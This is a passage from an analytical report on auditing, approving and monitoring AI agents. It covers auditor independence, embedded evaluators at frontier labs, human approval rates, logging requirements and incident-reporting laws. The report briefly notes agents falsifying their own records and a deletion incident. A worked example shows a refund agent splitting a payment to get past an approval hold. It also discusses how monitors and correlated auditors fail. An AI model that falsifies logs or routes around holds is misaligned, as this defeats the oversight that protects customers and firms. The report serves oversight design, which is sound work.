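To test their framework, Lupo and colleagues scored it and thirteen existing audit frameworks, including NIST's, on how well each could support continuous assurance. Most of the existing frameworks relied on documents and lacked automation, while theirs reached Level 4, "posture-ready". They designed both the framework and the benchmark, so the high score is not surprising. They also broke the Australian government's AI guardrails down into pass-or-fail checks for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. This is evidence that a company can translate a policy into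 automatic checks, but not that companies with such checks have fewer accidents.

### Constant measurement and independent judgement

Even with perfect monitoring, someone has to decide what to measure. Vadlamani and colleagues, who favour auditing throughout a system's life, give the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that its scores were equally accurate because a given score meant the same risk for both groups. The two sides reached opposite conclusions because they used different definitions of fairness.

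The same could happen with refunds. Suppose long-standing customers send 100 complaints, of which 50 are valid, and new customers send 100, of which 18 are valid.

| | Approved | Of which valid | Refused | Of which valid | Valid claims refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-standing customers | 50 | 45 | 50 | 5 | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| New customers | 10 | 9 | 90 | 9 | 9 of 18 (50%) |

Among both new and long-standing customers, 90% of the agent's approvals and 90% of its refusals are correct, but honest new customers are five times as likely to be refused a refund as honest long-standing ones. A dashboard that tracked the accuracy of decisions every minute would show no difference between the groups, and the retailer has little reason to measure how often honest customers in each group are refused. An outside auditor who spent an afternoon checking this might do more good than a year of monitoring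 accuracy.

Although continuous checks are better for detecting changes, an outside auditor can better judge whether the company is monitoring the right things. A sensible standard would let the company run the checks but have the auditor choose some of them, review the alarms that staff dismissed and rerun a sample of the checks. The auditor could then visit once or twice a year and still learn what happened between visits.

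### Auditors, shared models and altered records

Professional rules classify an auditor as either independent or not, based mostly on financial and personal ties. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that audits of agents need a finer scale, with a grade from 0 to 3 on each of three matters: who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade would be the lowest of the three.

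Shared technology is the least familiar of these. Many auditors now use AI to read records, as METR did at OpenAI, and an auditor's AI may run on the same model as the agent. Suppose the agent and the auditor each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, only 1% of faults escape both. In general, if each misses a fault with probability *p* and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss it with probability *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). At a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% of faults escape both. At a correlation of 1, the full 10% escape, because the auditor catches none of the faults the agent missed.

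Adding auditors of the same kind hardly helps. If the auditors' misses have a correlation of ρ, *n* auditors are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent opinions. At a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to 1.8 independent opinions, and adding more can never bring the total above two. Using different models does not guarantee independence either. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families amounted to roughly two independent votes. Auditors can fail together even when they share no parts, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Knight and Leveson found that 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than chance would predict.

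Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit, using a human team, a second agent and the provider's logs, would find 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This figure is a model estimate, not a field result. They assume that 90% of the misses of an auditor from the same family as the agent have a cause the two share, and that an internal team has a 0.6 probability of reporting a fault. They also find that such an audit catches nothing in half the classes of fault. That result does not depend on those two values, but it does depend on how they defined the classes.

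Evidence gets a grade of 0 if it is the agent's own account of what it did, and a grade of 1 if it consists of logs the provider controls. At grade 2, the provider gives an outside party a digital fingerprint of its logs, so that later changes can be detected. At grade 3, protected hardware produces the records, so that nobody can fabricate them. Evidence at the lower grades is weak because agents can falsify their own records, as some did in the Hugging Face case.

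A genuine record can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander report on a company that took readings of 3,413 public web addresses and found that 82 might be partial. Of those, 74 had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most the instrument could take in. These 74 records were authentic and could have passed any test for tampering, but each covered only the start of its page. A refund log that stopped every afternoon when it reached its size limit would have the same fault, and the auditor would never see the evening's refunds.

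In an outside audit of the recruitment agent, a certifier that the company pays gets a 2 for control on the scale. A person who repeats the important checks by hand gets a 3 because they share no technology with the agent. If the logs sit on the company's own servers, the evidence gets a 1, and so does the whole audit. The company could raise that grade by storing fingerprints of the logs elsewhere, but not by hiring a more prestigious certifier. The scale measures only independence, though, and Ghanem and Al-Bander note that a badly designed audit can get a high grade and still produce irrelevant findings.

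### Outside assessors inside AI companies

Auditors of frontier models face a more basic problem of access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and its response to alarms, which testing the model cannot reveal. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same.

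Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started work on those terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six METR staff, with internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors; less for other evaluators | On site, within limits agreed for each assessor |
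| Scope | The risks of building and using its models | Set topics, such as the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Length | Promised as ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
| Redaction | Within preset categories, which Anthropic itself applies | Confidential information |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but OpenAI can request delays |

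OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that it appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the arrangement may well satisfy the White House accord, but not Altman's earlier pledge. A narrow scope has some merit, because an assessor with one topic and a deadline may finish the job. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot to learn how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task). But the company could steer assessors away from whatever worries it most. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a partial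 safeguard, OpenAI's agreement that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the first results from Anthropic's offices, an estimate of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The assessment took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, with some fifteen interviews and no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Outsiders therefore cannot check the estimate, though they know about this limit because METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

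METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Few firms would choose to publish that about themselves. Earlier terms still governed a separate review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and they allowed Anthropic to veto publication. Anthropic did not veto or redact anything, but readers of a favourable review would have had to wonder whether an unfavourable one would have been published.

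*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot review of four companies, METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with them had shaped the process. The dispute over the warning threshold is some evidence that closeness has not silenced METR. The objection about revocable authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares its visitors with resident bank examiners, but a bank cannot remove its examiners. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, the top grade for control requires access rights that the auditor can enforce,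 and METR has none. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

It is also doubtful whether this work should count as auditing. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Embedded assessors therefore have no agreed standard to apply, even though they see a great deal. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor does have a standard, but may barely look at the agent. Until better standards exist, assessors should publish as much of their evidence as they can, because readers have little else to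 judge the conclusion by.

An assessor at Anthropic or OpenAI does not examine the retailer's refund agent either. Assessing a complete agent remains expensive, according to an EconoTimes report on a talk by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face. A provider that advertises its developer's audit as covering the finished agent is making an unchecked claim.

### Questions to ask about an audit claim

A buyer or legislator can test most audit claims without technical knowledge.

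| Question | Sign of a weak claim |
|---|---|
| What did the auditor examine? | The certificate names a company and a standard, but no agent |
| Which dates does the opinion cover? | It gives a single date, or the provider has since changed the model or the permissions |
| What did the scope leave out? | The provider will show the certificate but not the scope statement |
| Who chose the measures and the pass marks? | The company reports that every check passed, without listing the checks |
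| How many cases did the auditor test, and who picked them? | There is a percentage but no number of cases, or the company supplied the sample |
| Who could have altered the records? | The only copy is on the company's servers, or the evidence is the agent's own summary |
| Which model did the auditor's AI tools use? | It comes from the same family as the agent's, or the auditor does not know |
| Who can end the auditor's access? | The company can do so at any time, and the report omits this |
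| What did the company remove before publication? | The report has no statement about redactions |
| What did the company fix as a result? | The report lists no faults, or lists them with no date for a second look |

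## Checking actions before they take effect

Checking an agent's action before it takes effect can prevent a loss. An auditor who samples June's refunds in July can find the wrong ones, but by then the retailer has paid them. A check at this point can also use details that no earlier test could include, such as the actual customer, the amount and the database the agent is about to change. Software can check every action, but people are slow and expensive, so whoever drafts the rule has to decide which actions a person should review.

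### Five ways to limit an action

A firm or a legislator can forbid a class of action, cap its amount or rate, hold each action until a person approves it, delay each action so that someone has time to cancel it, or let the agent act and have the result reviewed later.

| Option | Refund agent | Recruitment agent | Operations agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid | Paying an account that did not pay for the order | Contacting an applicant's present employer | Deleting backups |
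| Cap | $50,000 of refunds in any hour | 20 interview invitations per vacancy | Changes to one server at a time |
| Hold for approval | Refunds above $500 | Closing a vacancy early | Changing the structure of the customer database |
| Delay | Paying small refunds the next morning | Sending rejections a week after the closing date | Keeping deleted data for 30 days |
| Review later | Answering questions about orders | Rescheduling interviews | Changing the layout of a page |

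A delay lets the reviewer see many actions together. A recruiter who looks at 400 rejections before any are sent can notice that the agent has rejected women more often than men. A 30-day delay on deletion would also make an accident like the one at PocketOS much less serious, provided the agent could not shorten the delay.

China's May 2026 policy on agents uses a simpler scheme. According to Hogan Lovells' *The Month in 5 Bytes* (2026), it distinguishes decisions that only the user may make, decisions an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and decisions an agent may make alone. These three tiers correspond roughly to forbidding an action, holding it for approval and letting it run. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* adds that users keep the final say. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) recommends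 human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount.

### A rule for choosing

"High-stakes or irreversible" is a good start, but it leaves out volume. A drafter could ask four questions in order.

1. Could one action do more harm than the firm can pay for? If so, forbid the agent to take it and leave it to a person.
2. If not, could someone undo the action cheaply before it hurts anyone? Then let it run, with a cap on the total.
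3. If nobody could undo it, can it wait? Hold each action for approval if there are few of them. If there are many, delay them and review them in batches.
4. If it cannot wait either, cap the rate at an amount the firm can afford to get wrong.

Holding an action for review is worthwhile if the expected loss it prevents is greater than the cost of the hold, or *p* × *c* × *h* > *r*. Here *p* is the probability that the action is wrong, *c* is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, *h* is the loss that nobody could recover afterwards, and *r* is the cost of the hold. Suppose a clerk's time costs a retailer $1 per refund and the customer's annoyance at waiting costs another $1.50. If 1% of refunds are wrong and the clerk catches half of the errors, review is worthwhile only for refunds above $500.

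The loss *h* should include harm to everyone, but without regulation a firm will count mainly harm to itself, which is the main reason to require these checks by law.

### The refund agent's 10,000 payments

A clerk who looks up the order and reads the complaint needs about two minutes per refund, rather than the 30 seconds assumed earlier for a quick look. Approving all 10,000 refunds this way would take about 333 hours a day, or about 42 clerks working full time. Reviewing only the riskiest 2% would take 400 minutes a day, or just under seven hours.

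Suppose the retailer treats the 200 refunds above $500 as the riskiest and has a clerk check only those. They average $700, the other 9,800 average $40, and 1% of refunds of every size are wrong. Even a clerk who never made a mistake would stop only two wrong refunds a day, worth $1,400 in total. The other 98 wrong refunds would go out unchecked, and they come to $3,920 a day, or about $1.4 million a year, nearly three times what the clerk saves.

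The retailer could choose the 200 refunds better by looking for warning signs, such as a new account or a changed address. If 20% of those refunds were wrong, the clerk would see 40 of the day's 100 errors in the same 400 minutes. The retailer should also add up refunds to the same customer, because otherwise a $900 claim could pass as two claims of $450.

An hourly cap on refunds would limit the damage from a sudden fault. A normal day's refunds come to about $532,000, or $22,000 an hour. If a fault made the agent pay out ten times as much, a cap of $50,000 in any hour would stop it in under 15 minutes. The cap would not prevent the 98 small errors, which are part of the normal total.

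The retailer could wait until the next morning to pay the small refunds and have a clerk check a random 150 of them first, which takes five hours. At the usual error rate, the clerk would expect to find one or two mistakes. If a bad update had raised the rate to 10%, the clerk would expect 15. Stopping the whole batch at five mistakes would almost always catch the bad update and would stop a normal batch only about one day in 50. Checking a sample will not find every wrong refund, but it can reveal a widespread fault before the money leaves. Checking both the sample and the 200 held refunds takes less than 12 hours of work a day.

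None of these checks helps a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses, because a refusal moves no money and so never reaches the payment software. The retailer would have to include refusals in the daily sample, which the law could require.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to do five things:

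- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for "unexpected performance";
- stay aware of the human tendency to rely too much on a machine;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it;
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The human oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence. Neither article requires a person to approve every action. Of the three example agents, only the recruitment agent would normally have to meet these requirements.

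These duties are easiest to apply to a system that produces one output, such as a credit score, for a person to accept or reject. The recruitment agent instead reads a CV, compares it with others, ranks it, books interviews and writes to the applicant. A recruiter who overrides the ranking may find that the interviews are already full and the rejections already sent. To "reverse" a rejection, the recruiter then has to send the applicant a second letter. Stopping the agent halfway through can also leave some applicants with two appointments and others with none.

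Baum and colleagues suggest interpreting "unexpected performance" as something that can be seen across a whole run of actions rather than in a single action. On that reading, a provider could meet much of Article 14 by holding the complete shortlist and all the rejections until a recruiter had looked at them together. It is uncertain whether the authorities will accept this. Nannini and colleagues argue that any standard for Article 14 will have to address the oversight gap that multi-step work creates.

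### How carefully people approve actions

Most of the evidence on human approval concerns programmers, because coding agents were among the first to ask for permission in large numbers. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use such agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a destructive command or reading secret files, without looking at it closely. The figure was only slightly lower, at 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was 70% among those who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, and 43% among those who had not. The survey relies on self-reports and its sample is not representative, but developers have no obvious reason to exaggerate their own carelessness.

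Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission. That figure alone proves little, since most of the requests are probably safe. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check stopped 89% of the same commands.

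Anthropic sells the product that contains the automatic check. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and developers may be more careful with their own systems. Even so, the true catch rate would have to be much higher than 13.6% for human approval to be a strong safeguard. If the retailer's clerk did no better than 13.6%, the smallest refund worth holding would rise from $500 to about $1,800.

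The human reviewers also added very little to the automatic check. They stopped only six commands that it would have allowed, so using both would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943. On these figures, a law that required a person to approve every action in addition to an automatic check would create a lot of extra work and raise the share of commands stopped by about half a percentage point. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

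People stop paying attention after many approval requests, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". The requests also often don't give users enough information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user approval had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had switched to automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a set-up script may look harmless, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

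People are much better at catching an agent's mistakes when something looks wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes inserted a fault. They readily found faults that made a visible check fail, but often missed silent ones while feeling very confident. Supervision can also help outside programming. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising a web agent were less likely to fall for manipulative designs in 14 of 16 tasks, partly because they ended tasks when the agent did something odd. But eight of them said they switched between the agent's plan and its actions, and often missed actions because the screen changed too fast.

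In Anthropic's data, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. This suggests that users read the plans. It doesn't prove that they catch more dangers there, since they may reject a plan just because they want a different design.

A rule that requires human approval should limit how many requests each reviewer receives and require each request to describe the effect ("deletes 40,000 customer records, no copy exists") instead of the command. It should also require the firm to measure whether approval works. IMDA recommends monitoring how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond. An override rate of zero could mean that the agent made no mistakes or that reviewers aren't checking. A retailer could find out which by planting a few wrong refunds each week, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, and seeing whether reviewers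 reject them.

### Setting the limits in advance

Baum and colleagues argue in a September 2026 paper that if people review single actions badly, they may do better by deciding beforehand what the agent may do. The person responsible for the agent writes an "agenda" that states what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values it should weigh in unclear cases, and when it must hand a decision back. The person then reads the records and revises the agenda. People still approve single actions, but only where the agenda requires it.

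The paper's main example is an agent that manages a research-group leader's correspondence. It declines meetings, each time for a sensible reason, such as a full calendar. Over a week, most of the meetings it declines are with students who wanted supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. Having the leader approve each refusal would not have helped, because no single refusal was wrong. Once she sees the pattern, she can write into the agenda that students come first.

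The students have already lost a week of supervision by then. The method is good at preventing a problem from recurring, but it prevents the first occurrence only if someone anticipated it. That limitation is acceptable for meetings but not for deleted databases.

Baum and colleagues also acknowledge that a firm could produce agendas and inspection records that nobody uses, giving an illusion of control. Their account covers a single person in charge of an agent, and they say it would need further work to cover an institution. All three example deployers are institutions. By their own standard, a firm should postpone a high-risk use unless it can express the agenda in a form the agent follows, check the agent's conduct against it, and change it promptly. They think the record of deployed agents suggests that these conditions are not yet met. Their argument is philosophical and has not been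 tested by experiment, but a legislator could adopt the three conditions as questions for a provider to answer before launch.

An agenda written by the deployer will reflect the deployer's interests. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) would give the limits legal force. It proposes registering each agent to an identified person or company and checking each act, as it happens, against machine-readable contracts and the law then in force. This could help a customer whom the retailer's own rules ignore. But it assumes that terms such as "reasonable" and "good faith" can be written in a form that software can apply within milliseconds, and the paper lists testing among its open questions.

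### Regulating sequences of actions

Another proposal limits how long an agent may act alone. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, objects to laws that measure danger by the computing power used in training, because an agent can also gain ability from the computing it does while working, for instance by trying out many plans. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly criticize the AI Act for classifying models mainly by training compute.

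Osogami would regulate the sequence of actions instead. He argues that developers can recognise and remove single actions that are harmful, and that a few actions together add little risk, but nobody can be sure that thousands or millions of actions chosen to reach a goal are safe. In the simplest version of his rule, the agent may take *T* actions in a row once experience has shown that every sequence of *T* − 1 actions carries very low risk. An authority would need to observe only the agent's actions, not the state of the world around it.

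Osogami is concerned with human extinction, and his premise about single actions fits ordinary business agents poorly, as the PocketOS deletion took only one call. Extending runs step by step can also hide growing risk. If each added action brings a 0.01% chance of disaster, no single extension looks important, but a run of 10,000 actions has a 63% chance of disaster. Testers would have to measure the risk of the whole run again at each length, which takes a very large number of runs when disasters are rare.

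The order of an agent's actions can matter more than their number. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that what an agent retrieves in an early step can end up in an email it writes later. A rule could let the recruitment agent read salary records and email applicants, but hold any email to an applicant that it writes after reading the records. This is more precise than limiting the number of actions, but whoever writes the rule has to anticipate the combination.

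### Tasks nobody foresaw

Both proposals work least well on tasks that nobody planned for, which are also the tasks where agents are most useful. CERNAI (2026) notes that agents can chain actions in sequences no developer anticipated. Research has been of little help so far. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers on validating agents and similar systems by their main concern, and only 14 dealt mainly with whether acceptable behaviour lasts over time.

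Suppose a data centre starts to fail at 3 a.m., and the operations agent decides to move the customer records to another one, a situation no rule covers. Under Baum and colleagues' approach, the agenda should tell the agent to hand over to an engineer when a situation is new. That works if the software recognises the situation as new and an engineer is awake. Otherwise, the agent either waits while the data centre fails or goes ahead without limits. Under Osogami's rule, an agent cleared for 50 actions stops after 50, which could leave only half the records moved and would not prevent the agent from erasing the originals with its third action.

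A default rule based on whether an action can be undone works better than either. The agent could take any unlisted action that is reversible but would need an engineer's approval for the rest. It could then copy the records at once but would have to wait before erasing the originals, even if the rule's drafter had never imagined the failing data centre. Software outside the agent would have to identify which actions are reversible, which is feasible for most database commands but much harder for an email, whose consequences depend on who reads it.

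### The precedent in securities trading

The US has required automatic checks on machine-made decisions in share trading since 2011. Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, applies to brokers that can send orders straight to an exchange. Some brokers had let customers use their connection to send orders that nobody checked first. Brokers must now have controls that reject an order if it would take the customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size looks wrong, or if it looks like a duplicate. The broker, not its customer, must generally control these checks.

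Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, had been subject to the rule for about a year when it installed new software in the summer of 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician failed to copy the software to one of eight servers. On 1 August, that server began running an old function that kept sending orders after the customer's order had been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight sent millions of orders while processing 212 customer orders, and traded 397 million shares. It lost more than $460 million.

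A limit on the total size of Knight's unwanted orders would have stopped them, but a check on each order's size probably would not have, because each was small. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares ended up, but nobody had connected it to the software that sent the orders. The firm relied on staff to watch its positions on a screen. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, and nobody acted on them.

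The SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking the rule. The rule required controls that act before each order, but the SEC did not establish that Knight's controls were inadequate until after the loss. An examiner could have found the missing connection in July by deliberately pushing the account past $2 million in a test. The case shows that a legal duty to have a check does little good until someone tests whether the check works. One failure does not show that the rule is useless, however, because the losses that controls prevent go unreported.

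Three parts of the precedent suit agents well. First, the duty falls on the firm that controls the connection. For agents, that could be the payment company or the cloud provider, whose software the agent cannot rewrite. Second, the limits cover totals as well as single orders. Third, the checks are automatic, and the evidence on human attention strongly supports automatic checks when there are thousands of actions.

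The precedent fits less well because trading orders are so uniform. An order has a few fields, such as the share, quantity and price, and a broker can compare that price with the current market price and add up its own exposure in dollars. Refunds are nearly as simple, so the retailer could copy the trading rule almost unchanged. The operations agent's cap might count deleted records or altered servers, but one wrong line in a settings file can do more damage than a thousand other changes. A running total can't show that a recruitment agent is unfair, so the closest equivalent is a review of the delayed batch.

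*Proof of Execution* (2026) reports that FINRA, which supervises US brokers, first addressed AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks in December 2025, in a report that gave advice on supervision, records, testing and monitoring. An order from such an agent has to pass the same automatic controls as any other order, but those controls do not cover an email in which the agent tells a client to place the order.

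## Monitoring, inspecting and stopping agents in use

The SEC could reconstruct Knight Capital's failure because brokers have to keep detailed records of their orders. An AI agent often leaves much less of a record. If a retailer's refund agent pays the wrong person, the retailer may know only that a payment went out. Anyone who later monitors the agent, inspects it or orders it to stop has to work from its records, so a rule for agents in use should first specify what those records must contain.

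### What a usable record contains

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five questions that an investigator has to answer about an agent's action, and names a matching property of the record for each: what happened (action recoverability), in what context (lifecycle coverage), whether it followed the rules (policy checkability), who was responsible (responsibility attribution), and whether the evidence is trustworthy (evidence integrity).

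Suppose a customer returns a $960 camera and complains that she never got her money back. The retailer's payment list shows two refunds of $480 for her order. The retailer's AI agent had first tried to refund the full $960, but the payment software held the refund for a clerk's approval because it exceeded $500. The agent then split it into two payments that didn't need approval and sent them to a card number from an email that a fraudster had written in the customer's name. To find this out, the retailer needs five kinds of records.

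| Question | Records needed | What the retailer would otherwise miss |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Every call to a tool, with the amount, the card number and the reply | The money went to a card the customer does not own |
| In what context? | Held, blocked and repeated attempts | The two payments were a way around the hold |
| Did it follow the rules? | The limit in force that day, and who approved each payment | No clerk approved a refund that needed approval |
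| Who was responsible? | The email, the versions of the model and instructions, and any other agent involved | A fraudster supplied the card number, and the agent accepted it |
| Is the evidence trustworthy? | A digital fingerprint of the log, stored outside the retailer | Someone edited the log after the complaint |

A list of completed payments would show two ordinary refunds below the limit. If the list has no field for the clerk's approval, recording more payments in the same way would not show whether the approval rule was followed. Nian and colleagues prove that if a log never includes a field that a rule depends on, nobody can tell from the log whether any action complied with that rule.

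Detailed logs also contain a lot of personal data, and European data protection law requires firms to keep no more than they need. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but don't resolve it. The retailer could reduce the conflict by masking most of each card number and deleting the complaint itself once the time for disputes has passed.

### Detecting, enforcing and recovering

Nian and colleagues divide the work of making agents auditable into three parts. *Detecting* happens before deployment, when software scans the agent's code for faults such as a payment function that writes no log. *Enforcing* happens while the agent runs, when software between the agent and its tools checks each call, blocks or holds it if necessary, and records the decision. *Recovering* happens afterwards, when an investigator reconstructs events from the surviving evidence. Auditing depends mostly on enforcement,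 because a scan cannot show what the agent will actually do and an investigator cannot recover details that nobody recorded. However, the enforcement software can often identify which agent made a call but not who gave that agent its task.

A separate experiment supports each part. For detection, a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects found 617 security faults, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the language model. Because the scan looked for security faults, it is only indirect evidence about records, but it suggests that such projects would struggle to produce trustworthy ones.

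In the enforcement test, the researchers' software blocked all 48 attacks they had prepared and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Dividing three by 48 gives an upper limit of about 6% on the share of similar attacks that could still get through, and real attackers would also try different ones. If the software flagged refunds at the same rate, it would wrongly stop 120 of the agent's 10,000 refunds a day, which would take a clerk four hours to clear. For a legislator, the more useful result is that the software added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each call, including the time to produce a signed record. A language model usually takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so a firm can hardly argue that good logs would slow its agent down.

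The third experiment involved groups of four to six agents whose logs had disappeared. The researchers had hidden a statistical mark in each agent's writing, which let them attribute 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. In a harsher test that removed every agent's identifier, accuracy in attributing work to agents fell to 21% to 24%, compared with at most 4% for other methods. The technique works only if someone added the marks beforehand, and it cannot show whether a payment broke a rule.

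Nian and colleagues built all three tools themselves and have not yet fully audited a deployed agent. But their argument about timing does not depend on the exact figures. A legislator who wants reliable review after harm has to require the records before the agent acts.

### Duties to watch and report

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system, such as the recruitment agent, to log events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring. The article specifies what a log must contain only for some biometric systems, so providers of other systems could comply and still leave out information that matters in a dispute. The Act also requires logs to be kept for only six months at minimum, which is short for applicants who may take years to notice a pattern of discrimination.

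Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance in use, following a written plan. Where relevant, this includes how the system interacts with other AI systems. If the provider learns of a serious incident, Article 73 requires it to tell the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the purpose of this reporting as early warning of harmful patterns. The warning is limited because an incident counts as serious only if it involves a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

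Published start dates for these duties conflict. The artificialintelligenceact.eu page *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, the date in the original Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives the same date for AI in some regulated products. That is hard to reconcile with the 2028 date that the Omnibus set for high-risk rules on those products. For the recruitment agent, the duties presumably start with the other high-risk rules on 2 December 2027, but a provider should check the amended text.

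Other laws put the duty on the model's developer. Article 55 of the AI Act has applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that these state laws share core priorities with international approaches and are influencing a possible federal bill.

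Two House bills from July 2026 go further. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

| Law or bill | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Is an unauthorised but harmless act covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious harm of the kinds listed above | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | No |
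| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | Usually not, though the code includes serious security breaches |
| SB 53 | Developer of a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Catastrophic harm; injury from loss of control or stolen weights; some deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Only deception that materially raises catastrophic risk |
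| RAISE Act | The largest developers of such models | Follows California's definition closely | 72 hours | As in California |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Large frontier developers | Four kinds of incident | 72 hours | Often, since three of the four need no harm |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Company earning at least $500 million a year from such models | Includes concealment, resisting shutdown and loss of control | 15 days | Yes, if it meets one of these definitions outside a test |

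The deadline and triggers for the FRONTIER Act come from *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill.

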